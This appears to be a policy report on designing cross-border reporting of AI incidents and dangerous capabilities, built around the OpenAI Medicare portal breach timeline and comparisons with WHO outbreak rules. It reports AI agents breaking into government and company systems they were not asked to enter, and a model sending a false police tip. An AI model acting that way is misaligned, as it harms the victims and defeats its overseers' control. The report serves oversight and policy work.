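# Designing cross-border reporting of dangerous AI capabilities and incidents among democracies

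## What has to cross the border, and who holds it

In cross-border reporting of AI dangers, whoever first learns that an AI system is dangerous warns governments in other countries that may have to act. Most of these systems are frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. A few companies, most of them American, build these models, test them before release and monitor them afterwards. Organisations all over the world use them, and a model that can break into a computer in one country can usually break into one in another. The companies therefore hold information that foreign governments need, but the rules for sharing it are limited. Even in the United States, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no federal law clearly requires a company to report that one of its AI agents (a model that acts on its own through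 software tools) has broken out and hacked somebody.

A case from late 2026 shows what such a warning can look like. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had issued a public warning on December 2 without describing the discoveries. A day later, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), took questions from journalists. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported him as saying that the discovery was new and valid, that it concerned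 algorithms now in use, and that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms, and he said it was for the NSA to answer who had made the discovery and why the details were secret.

Britain did get the warning, but outsiders cannot work out how quickly, because the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries as well as their methods. An ally without a classified channel had only the NSA's public notice. It was so sparse that Whitehouse had to explain that it did not refer to a paper Anthropic had published two days earlier, about a theoretical attack on the next generation of encryption. The two governments also reacted differently. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and the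 two companies brought their own move forward to the first half of 2027. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, which gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. It may have had good reason, since Whitehouse estimates that about 70% of UK internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. But outsiders cannot tell whether the two governments had different evidence or weighed the same evidence differently.

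### Incidents, near misses and capability findings

The cryptography case is one of three kinds of material that may need to cross a border, and they differ too much for a single rule to fit them all well.

An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm or to a breach of someone's systems or controls. In an example from Fischer and Presta, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked for comment. Incidents are urgent because the flaw the model used stays open until somebody fixes it. The developer and the victim can also compare evidence, since the developer has a record of what the model did and the victim has a record of what happened to its servers. Most of the technical need for secrecy ends once the victims have repaired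 the flaw, and the remaining reasons for secrecy are largely embarrassment and fear of lawsuits.

A *near miss* is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses ten real and structured cases to test criteria for deciding when an AI event needs an international response. In one case, a flaw in a platform for AI agents exposed a database. The resulting harm rated 2 to 3 on a severity scale where 5 is catastrophic, but it would have rated 4 or 5 if someone had fully exploited the flaw. Because some harm did occur, the case is close to the line between a near miss and an incident. The criteria put it in the middle category, "alert", for events that other countries should hear about but that don't require a joint response. The same criteria discarded another near miss, an alleged plot to use the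 poison ricin, so a rule written with near misses in mind will not cover all of them.

The evidence for a near miss is partly a guess about what would have happened, and there is often no victim to complain, so the holder can easily bury it. The people who urgently need the information are those who unknowingly run systems with the same flaw. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) observed that public incident databases recorded tangible harms from deployed systems but left out near misses, vulnerabilities and anticipated risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) still made explicit coverage of near misses a separate criterion when comparing official reporting arrangements.

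A *capability finding* is a test result showing that a model can do something dangerous, whether or not it has done harm. The cryptographic weaknesses are one example. Another is OpenAI's announcement that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest cybersecurity abilities (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Such a finding can be urgent before any attack, depending on how soon the model will be released or how soon another developer's model can do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

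Secrecy is hardest with capability findings, because the evidence for a finding can itself be dangerous. Showing a government why a cryptographic attack works gives it the attack. How much this matters varies by finding, even within one company. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in some detail how a model had found better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in production. The company withheld the method for a December finding, which concerned algorithms in use.

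Gomez and colleagues would allow escalation before any harm occurs if three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single actor can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself. The same reasoning works well for capability findings, but Gomez and colleagues apply it to what developers observe once a model is in production, and treat testing before deployment as an earlier stage where the question of escalation does not yet arise. The cryptography case is hard to reconcile with this, because the models were unreleased and the finding still concerned every government whose networks rely on the affected algorithms.

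Proposals differ on how much a reporting system should cover. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts any event that caused or could have caused harm as an incident, including near misses. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has proposed a voluntary system that would include dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade body, takes a narrower position. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reserves formal reports for events above a defined threshold and leaves near misses to voluntary channels. Its members' voluntary sharing agreement also covers "capabilities of concern". The Forum argues that broad reporting duties bury serious reports under trivial ones and discourage firms from sharing early signals.

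The Forum's members would have to do the reporting, so it is no surprise that they prefer a narrow duty, but the worry about volume is sound. The scheme's weakness is that a government would hear of something like the cryptographic weaknesses only if the company volunteered them, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. A designer who keeps the three kinds separate can set a different duty and speed for each instead of relying on one threshold.

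### The reporting chain

In its simplest form a warning passes through four pairs of hands:

developer or outside tester → home government → receiving government → affected organisation

The developer knows most about its model's capabilities, behaviour and emerging risks, as Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet concluded in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. It can replay what the model did and test whether the model will do it again. It sees much less of what happens outside its own systems. Gomez and colleagues stress that if a model helps somebody with a weapon, or a thief copies the model, the developer may observe the act but never learn of the damage. An outside tester knows even less, because it sees only the version it received and the tests it ran, but it may be the first to notice that something has gone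 wrong.

The *home government* is the government of the country where the developer is based. It can add intelligence about who might exploit a weakness, and it has the most say over what information is shared further. In the cryptography case, for example, officials in Washington worked out with the companies what to disclose and when. But the home government cannot easily see how exposed other countries are.

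The *receiving government* has that knowledge. It is an allied government that gets a notice whether or not the danger has affected it. Whitehouse's figure for the share of British traffic with post-quantum protection is the sort of fact that helps a government decide how to respond to a general warning, and the American side would have had no particular reason to have it. The last party in the chain is the *affected organisation*, the hospital, bank or agency whose system the model entered or could enter. Only this organisation can check its own records and fix its own software, and it may not know about the problem until someone tells it.

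Real warnings do not always follow this order. After an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the company warned the agency concerned by emailing its inbox for public tip-offs, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) documents. OpenAI later apologised for how it handled the matter in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

Splitting knowledge this way limits what any rule can achieve. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* argues that a condition for raising the alarm works only if it is clear who has access to which data at each stage. For example, a duty to report "serious harm abroad" requires the developer to report a fact that only the victim has.

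In an alliance of democracies, the United States would also be the home government for most notices, and nearly every other member would mainly receive them. An ally with few findings of its own cannot easily threaten to withhold them. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, which it calls the organisations at the frontier of AI development: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All are American or American-owned, including DeepMind, which has its head office in London but belongs to Google. The trade body's own list leaves out some serious developers, among them Elon Musk's xAI, also American, and the Chinese laboratories, which no arrangement among democracies would cover.

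Allies have looked for other kinds of leverage. The Australian review advised the government to keep encouraging frontier companies to set up research, training and safety work in Australia, and said openly that the purpose was to maximise leverage over them. In November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced "mandatory" safeguards for AI companies operating in the country, which will include breach reporting and independent checks of frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Such a law applies to developers directly, so Australia would not have to wait for Washington to pass information on. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that middle powers, anxious about their cybersecurity after the latest leaps in AI models, are stronger together than apart. The United States also depends a little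 on its allies, because other countries hold the evidence of harm that occurs there, which American developers and officials cannot see for themselves.

*Government evaluators*, state bodies that test frontier models, could even things out somewhat. They include the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and several countries' evaluators already work together in an international network. An evaluator can produce a capability finding that a government holds from the start, but only if it has access to the model. That access began as a voluntary commitment. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* records that some developers promised British bodies early or priority access. Britain's evaluator also works closely with the people who would act on a finding. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) joined in issuing the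 Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a package of protective measures.

Four more terms describe how a notice moves along the chain. A *focal point* is the one staffed office in each country that sends and receives notices, so that other countries know whom to contact. A *hub* is a shared office or system that receives notices and passes them to members. The Frontier Model Forum has been something like a hub for its member companies since they signed a sharing agreement in March 2025. In May 2026 it was still only exploring how to share with governments.

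A *trigger* is the condition that requires someone to send a notice, and a *clock* is a time limit and the moment it starts. Clocks vary widely among American state laws. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but 24 hours from discovery if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. The starting moment matters as much as the time limit, since a company can "discover" an incident when an analyst first sees an odd record or when the investigation closes weeks later. The Forum warns that deadlines that assume a finished analysis will produce premature and unreliable reports. This objection is fair if everything must be reported at once, but weak if the first notice can be short and the sender can state what is not yet known.

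### Four tests for any design

Whatever form an arrangement takes, four questions decide whether warnings will pass through it.

*Trust* comes first, and it must be mutual. The receiver must believe a notice it often cannot check, and the sender must believe the receiver will not leak it or exploit it commercially. *Secrecy* is the problem of telling the receiver enough to act on without spreading the means of attack. The *incentive to report* is what the holder of bad news stands to gain or lose by passing it on. A company could face fines and lawsuits or lose customers, and the Forum observes that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear such consequences.

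The last test is *speed*. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned about frontier AI. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) describes officials calling for urgent action against AI-assisted hacking, and Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) quotes the agencies' statement that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years". The warning is evidence that close allies can already agree on a general assessment of frontier models, but a notice about a specific model and a specific weakness is harder to share and has to move faster.

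The tests conflict. When officials clear a secret document line by line, they protect the source but delay the notice by days. With a very short deadline, the notice goes out quickly but contains too little for the receiver to verify it.

Governments have faced this combination before, in disease outbreaks, nuclear accidents and cyber attacks. Finance and aviation also have well-developed reporting rules, and Gomez and colleagues borrow from both. But outbreak, nuclear and cyber reporting fit the problem between governments more closely, because the danger itself can cross a border and the first evidence is held by someone who may lose by sharing it. Outbreak reporting has the longest experience with incentives. It also offers a model for acting before the harm is large, since the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations require a state to report even a single case of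 smallpox. Nuclear accident warning is a test of how quickly states that may distrust one another can alert each other. Cyber threat sharing is the closest to AI reporting in its secrecy and its reliance on companies. The comparisons are weakest where an AI finding comes before any harm, so that there is no patient or radiation reading to point to, and where a private firm holds the only evidence.

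## Where the time went in the Australian Medicare case

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that operates Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Prime Minister's office did not hear about it until three months later. The agent ran on an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI had asked it to research government spending on medicines, not to break into anything. It obtained internal files and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct consequences minor.

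The dates are unusually firm because a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in late November. Most of the timeline below comes from Information Age, which reviewed those documents. The entries on the Australian Signals Directorate and the first contact with OpenAI come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post drawing on Guardian reporting. All dates are Australian.

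| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since entry |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal at around 4 to 5 am | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff found the email at 2.12 pm | 84 |
| 14 September | After the weekend, staff began checking whether the weakness was real | 87 |
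| 15 September | Staff confirmed the weakness, and the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency | 88 |
| 19 September | The news reached the Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia contacted OpenAI for details for the first time | 95 |
| 24 September | Albanese told the public | 97 |

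Albanese dated the entry to 18 June, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). The two dates probably refer to the same moment, since it was still 18 June in the United States.

The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident 92 days after OpenAI's agent entered the portal. OpenAI took 54 days (about 59% of the total) to detect what its agent had done, then another 29 (about 32%) to tell anyone in Australia. The last 9 days (about 10%) passed within the Australian government. The split between detection and disclosure is slightly uncertain because 12 August is the latest date on which OpenAI can have recorded the incident. If its staff knew earlier, some of the 54 days should be counted as delay in disclosure.

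### Fifty-four days to notice

OpenAI had the evidence from the start in its own records of what the agent did, but nobody there was checking them. The company went back through its records only after other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July. Its staff then searched billions of training and test runs and found the Medicare entry. The search was still going on in October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that it covered around 50 petabytes of data and cost more than US$500,000 a day. This part of the delay was a failure of monitoring, and it could easily have lasted much longer without the Hugging Face break-in.

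Services Australia held the other half of the evidence on its own servers and did not notice the breach either. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed with a suggestion at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the breach might not have been discovered without the company's email.

OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in the research environments where the agent ran. It also says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and paged staff for an urgent review. This is the company's assessment of its own system, but monitoring is aimed at the longest part of the delay, the time before the incident was discovered. A reporting deadline would not shorten that part, since the clock normally starts when the company discovers the incident. Under a 72-hour limit like New York's, Services Australia would have heard in mid-August, about 26 days sooner, but the 54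 days before that would not have changed.

Detection also took the longest when an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model sent the tip in July, Anthropic discovered it in late September, and the police were notified in early October.

### Twenty-nine days to tell Australia

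By mid-August OpenAI knew that its agent had been inside a foreign government's system, but it chose to wait before giving notice. No law required it to notify sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notifying was at their own discretion, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

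OpenAI says it wanted to give a full account and needed time to investigate. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, quote its admission that "we should have shared preliminary findings sooner". Kwon similarly told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts and had learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information".

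Waiting achieved very little in this case, although a first reading of the records can be wrong and a false alarm about a government health system would do some damage. In its five-paragraph email, OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, such as passwords and keys. Bot Mutiny relates that in its public account at the end of September, the company listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. So after four weeks of investigation, the notice still conflicted with OpenAI's later account on a point that any security team would want to know about. For about a month, OpenAI knew of a weakness in an Australian government system that the system's owner did not know about. The weakness stayed open in the meantime, since Services Australia could still confirm it on 15 September.

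Services Australia's inbox for public tip-offs was also a poor place to send the notice, and OpenAI described the matter as a "security vulnerability", the kind of report such an inbox exists to receive. The company had more direct routes. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, earlier in September, and Marles said Altman did not mention the incident.

Since there was no outside rule, OpenAI decided which agencies to tell and when. Its agents had also been active on other Australian government sites. It told the Victorian health department on the same day as Services Australia, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau eight days later, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare six days after that, on the day Albanese went public. The company said it had not told the institute sooner because the activity had looked like ordinary public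 access and so fell below its threshold for disclosure. It did not otherwise explain its thresholds.

It is unclear whether another government knew before Canberra did. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended, but Information Age gives neither names nor dates for them. Canberra's information came from an email OpenAI sent directly to the affected agency. The Australian timeline does not mention any role for American officials in the warning. According to Hoefer, the White House did not tell developers to disclose such incidents immediately until October.

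### Nine days inside the government

The email went unread for almost 36 hours because Services Australia checked the inbox once a day. OpenAI shares the blame for that delay because it chose the address. Australia was responsible for the rest of the nine days.

Staff began to triage the email on a Friday afternoon and started testing its claims on the Monday. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" that his team was investigating "a potential vulnerability". Analysts worked overnight and confirmed the vulnerability on the Tuesday. These steps are reasonable for an ordinary software flaw. The news then took another four days to reach the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

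The technical staff were doing their job, which was to find out whether the vulnerability was real and fix it. The mistake seems to have been in how the agency sorted the report. The email stated plainly that an OpenAI model had found and used the weakness, which was the fact that mattered to ministers, but the agency handled the report as a vulnerability to verify. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) reached a similar conclusion in its rapid review. It judged that the government's procedures were well designed and tested for malicious cyber activity, but not designed for a novel incident of this kind. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they did not consider its wider policy and strategic implications early on. The department wanted the technical agencies and the National Cyber Security Coordinator to share information faster.

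Even specialists found the incident hard to classify. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in September that it was still unclear whether it counted as a hack. By early October, neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had released the agent's activity logs. If a reporting trigger requires officials to agree that an event is a cyber attack before they pass it on, they may spend the first week debating the definition.

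Services Australia was also slow to follow up with OpenAI, which knew the most about the breach. OpenAI's email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but the agency first asked for details twelve days later, on 22 September. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, told Fortune that the government did not have an account of the agent's actions that it trusted until OpenAI gave it a technical briefing that same day. The tabled messages show that government staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready.

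OpenAI and Services Australia made much the same mistake by holding the news back while they checked the facts, when they could have passed on a short warning and kept checking. Services Australia's delay was far shorter, at nine of the 92 days, but it would remain even if a developer noticed an incident at once and reported it within the hour. The delay was tolerable in the Medicare case because the agent had left and the data were not very sensitive. If an agent were still active inside a hospital network, nine days would probably be far too long.

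### The rapid review and the planned law

Albanese's government commissioned the review in September. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* called for advice on reporting thresholds and pathways, escalation inside government, and what AI companies should have to disclose. They also linked the review to Australia's part in a global effort to agree common standards for reporting safety incidents. The department worked with the Australian Signals Directorate and Services Australia, two of the agencies whose handling was in question, so the review was not an outside audit. It still found fault on both sides. PM&C called the timeliness and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate" but described the company's cooperation since then as constructive.

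Three of its 18 recommendations deal directly with the flow of information. The government should consider mandatory AI safety reporting with time limits, covering misaligned behaviour (an AI system acting against its developers' or users' intentions) as well as cyber incidents. It should build closer exchanges with frontier developers, for instance by working with OpenAI's taskforce for Australia and placing officials inside the companies. It should also look at ways to encourage prompt reports of incidents and near misses. The recommendation's example is legal protection for those who come forward, modelled on Australia's "Limited Use" rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Those rules restrict what agencies may do with information a company gives them about a cyber incident.

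Another recommendation, however, could slow reporting. It asks officials to consider criminal penalties for "egregious" breaches of regulation, and a new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by a model it developed. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report, which records what engineers knew and when, is as useful to a prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. A company that fears the new offence will want its lawyers to read every notice before it goes out. The two recommendations are compatible if the law protects the report while still punishing the conduct, but Australia has not yet explained how it would do this.

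On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations and announced an accompanying law. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties" on AI companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of incidents or that refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report.

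Much of the plan is still vague. Albanese told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting, but the text only recommends that the government consider it. He also had not said how fast "rapidly" is, what event would start the reporting period or which office would receive the notice. These are the points on which the Medicare email went wrong.

If the law works as intended, it should cut most of the 29 days. It could also shorten detection. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies would have to maintain security controls at every stage of development, and the Medicare agent was running in internal training and evaluation when it got out. Whether an Australian regulator could enforce that duty inside an American laboratory is less certain. A duty on companies will not change the nine days, which depend on the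 Australian government's own procedures. When a reporter asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws, Albanese did not answer directly.

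## Why states report or hide disease outbreaks

Governments that discover a disease outbreak have long been tempted to hold back bad news, as OpenAI was in the Medicare case. Since 2007, a treaty called the International Health Regulations (2005) has set reporting deadlines. The World Health Organization (WHO) runs the system, and almost every country takes part. Designers of AI warnings can learn from its record because researchers have measured reporting delays across hundreds of outbreaks, and because some countries that gave prompt warning suffered for it.

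### What SARS exposed

The earlier regulations required governments to notify the WHO only of cholera, yellow fever and plague, and the WHO could not enforce even that. *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* reports that governments often stayed silent because they feared that other countries would overreact and restrict travel and trade. Their fear was reasonable, as Peru lost $790 million after it reported cholera in 1991, according to Malani and Laxminarayan (2007) in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*. *Outbreak-Related Travel Restrictions* says that negotiators began revising the rules in 1995 because governments had complied unevenly during Peru's epidemic and the later outbreaks of plague in India and Ebola in Zaire.

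When severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in southern China, health authorities in Guangdong province told the national ministry in Beijing about a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases in November 2002. The ministry reported 300 cases and five deaths to the WHO on 11 February 2003, and later acknowledged that the outbreak went back to 16 November. The delay was 87 days, based on the dates in *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*. Later in February, an infected doctor from Guangdong spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 people on his floor, including a tourist from Toronto and a flight attendant from Singapore. SARS spread to 29 countries, infected more than 8,000 people and cost the world economy an estimated $30 billion to $100 billion.

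China's silence did not breach the regulations, because their list covered only three old diseases and SARS was new. *Prospects for Emerging Infections in East and Southeast Asia* points out that the epidemic also showed how few countries had the laboratories and trained staff to catch a new infection quickly. In 2005, governments agreed to replace the list with a reporting test that works for unknown diseases, and to require every country to build minimum capacities for detection and reporting.

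### How the Regulations work

Each country designates a National IHR Focal Point, an office that the WHO can reach at all times. The focal point sends urgent messages to the WHO and collects information from hospitals, border posts and other parts of government. Services Australia's inbox for public tip-offs had neither function.

Annex 1 of the original text, WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), expects national authorities to be able to assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours. Article 6 then gives them 24 hours from the assessment to notify the WHO, so a government that keeps assessing never triggers the notification deadline. Several governments tried to fix this during the latest round of amendments. A compilation that WHO (2023) circulated records that India, New Zealand and the United States wanted to write the 48 hours into Article 6 itself, and that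 Russia and Malaysia proposed something similar. Article 6 as adopted contains no such limit.

Annex 2 tells officials what to notify. They ask four questions about an event:

1. Is its impact on public health serious?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

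A government must send a notice if the answer to any two of the four questions is yes. The Guangdong pneumonia would have met this threshold on the first two questions, before anyone had identified the virus. Governments must report even a single case of any of four diseases, without applying the test: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. An AI arrangement could have its own list of events that must always be reported. For a second group of diseases, which includes cholera and Ebola, officials must always work through the questions. Under the fourth question, the expectation of trade restrictions is a legal reason to report, but for the government concerned it is usually the best reason to keep quiet.

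Under the current text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), governments should keep the WHO informed and consult it even when they have too little information to complete the test. The WHO may not normally make this early information generally available to other countries until it declares an international emergency, confirms that the disease has crossed a border, or finds that one of a few other conditions is met, such as the country being unable to contain the outbreak alone. This gives the reporting country some protection, because its health ministry can ask for help without alerting trading partners on the same day, but neighbours may lose days in which they could have prepared.

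Outbreaks are harder to hide because the WHO does not have to wait for governments to report them. It may learn of an outbreak from news reports, doctors or another country, and then ask the government to verify it. The government has 24 hours to give a first reply and whatever public health information it has. If it turns down the WHO's offer to work together and the risk is large enough, the WHO should share what it knows with other countries. A government that finds an imported case must also, as far as practicable, tell the WHO within 24 hours.

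Article 43 is supposed to protect states that report outbreaks. Other governments may go beyond the WHO's advice, but their measures must rest on scientific evidence and must not restrict traffic more than a reasonable alternative would. A government that turns travellers away, or holds them for more than 24 hours, must send the WHO its reasons within 48 hours. The WHO can then ask the government to reconsider, but it cannot impose fines or lift a ban.

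### A small model of the choice

*Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) analyses the decision to report an outbreak as a signalling game, in which a government has private, imperfect evidence of an outbreak and other countries react to what it discloses. The simplified version below keeps only the paper's central trade-off between the medical help a report may bring and the trade sanctions it is also likely to bring.

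Suppose the government knows that it has an outbreak. If it reports, it receives help worth H and suffers a loss S from restrictions on trade and travel, so it ends up with H − S. If it hides the outbreak, there is a probability p that somebody exposes it. The government then suffers the loss S anyway, plus a penalty F for having hidden the outbreak, such as lost trust or a longer ban. If nobody exposes it, it loses nothing. Hiding therefore costs p(S + F) on average, and the government does better by reporting when H − S > −p(S + F). Rearranged, the condition is:

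H + pF > (1 − p)S

In the table, help is worth 20 and the penalty is 30 throughout.

| Chance of exposure (p) | Trade loss (S) | H + pF | (1 − p)S | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 29 | 70 | Hides |
| 0.8 | 100 | 44 | 20 | Reports |
| 0.3 | 40 | 29 | 28 | Reports, just |

When the trade loss is 100, the government switches to reporting once the chance of exposure passes about 62%. When the loss is 40, a chance of about 29% is enough. Penalties are a weak tool if exposure is unlikely, because the government expects to pay them only some of the time. Penalties alone would change the decision in the first row only if F rose from 30 to about 167. Help alone would have to roughly triple, to just over 61.

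Malani and Laxminarayan also found that not all sanctions discourage reporting. If other countries restrict trade with a government they merely suspect of hiding an outbreak, it can lose trade even if it stays silent. If a silent government in the simplified model loses 60 from suspicion alone, reporting adds only 40 to its losses. The government in the first row then chooses to report, by the same narrow margin as the one in the third. However, these restrictions also hurt countries with nothing to hide.

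The size of S depends partly on geography. *Travel restrictions as border frictions* (2026) estimates that border closures during COVID-19 cut trade by around 4% in countries like Australia and New Zealand, which are far from their partners and trade mostly by sea, and by close to 30% in countries with close neighbours and more trade by road and air. It found no lasting damage after restrictions ended, so lifting a ban quickly spares the reporting country much of the loss.

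The model leaves out the harm an outbreak does at home while officials hide it, which is a strong reason to report. It also fits the Medicare case badly. OpenAI reported even though it faced little chance of exposure, no legal penalty and little available help, conditions under which the model predicts silence. It may have worried about its reputation or about an employee talking, or thought it ought to report. The model is better for comparing incentives than for predicting what a particular government or company will do.

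### Failures of capacity and failures of will

A government can report late because it did not know about the outbreak or because it did not want to tell anyone. The remedies differ, so it matters which is more common.

Chan, Brewer and colleagues (2010), in *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection*, studied 281 outbreaks that the WHO had verified between 1996 and 2009. The median time from the start of an outbreak, meaning the first known symptoms or medical visit, was 23 days to its discovery and 32 days to the first public communication about it. Discovery got faster by an average of 7.3% a year and communication by 6.2%. Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, extended the data to 347 outbreaks and found slower average progress over the whole period, at 5.5% a year for discovery and 2.5% for communication.

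| Outbreaks, 1996–2014 | Median days to discovery | Median days to public communication |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 32 |
| Africa | 27 | 43 |
| Western Pacific | 5 | 19 |
| Most democratic quarter | 17 | 23 |
| Least democratic quarter | 10 | 32.5 |

Most of the median delay comes before discovery, when officials have nothing to report, so that part looks like a problem of capacity. The time between discovery and communication is harder to interpret, because officials may spend it on laboratory work or on keeping quiet. In the last two rows, the least democratic governments discovered outbreaks sooner than the most democratic ones but took longer to tell the public, which may point to concealment. However, Kluberg and colleagues saw no clear trend across all four quarters, and the gap between two medians is only a rough guide to the typical delay.

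They also compared outbreaks before and after June 2007, when the Regulations took effect. The rate of discovery was 84% higher afterwards, but public communication showed no significant change. The Regulations may explain little of the faster discovery, since the improvement appears even larger when the dividing line is 2005, two years before they applied. Both datasets are drawn from outbreaks that appeared in the WHO's own bulletins, so they omit any outbreak that a government successfully hid.

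*Concealing Disease* (Worsnop, 2019) used data on reporting times from 1996 to 2014 to test whether states report outbreaks late because they are unable or unwilling to report sooner. It found that unwillingness delayed reports and that inability alone did not explain the delay. Worsnop concludes that building surveillance capacity is critical but may not be enough unless policy also reduces the economic and political harm states face from reporting.

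Meningitis in Africa provides the closest thing to an experiment, because governments' incentives to report it changed twice. After an outbreak at the 1987 Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia made vaccination compulsory for pilgrims and reportedly concentrated its checks on travellers from countries where the disease was endemic, so a government that reported meningitis could expect its pilgrims to face closer checks. In 1996 the WHO and its partners began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could show their case numbers had crossed an epidemic threshold, which gave governments a reason to report.

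Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, followed 54 African countries through both changes. Under the Saudi rules, an extra 5% of countries stopped reporting meningitis each year, compared with the earlier trend. Under the vaccine scheme, about 6% more countries reported it each year. Reporting of measles, which neither policy covered, did not change in the same way. Meningitis reporting fell most outside the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 countries with a history of large epidemics. Countries outside the belt could stay silent and be believed more easily than those inside it, which could hardly have claimed to have no cases.

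The evidence for the vaccine scheme is stronger than the evidence for the Saudi rules. With measles as the comparison, the fall in reporting after the Saudi rules shrinks to 3.4% a year and is only weakly significant, while the later rise under the vaccine scheme remains. The scheme also came with a standard method for reporting meningitis, which may explain some of the rise. But that method should have had its largest effect inside the meningitis belt, and the rise was larger outside it. Making help conditional on a report can therefore bring in reports that no legal duty had produced.

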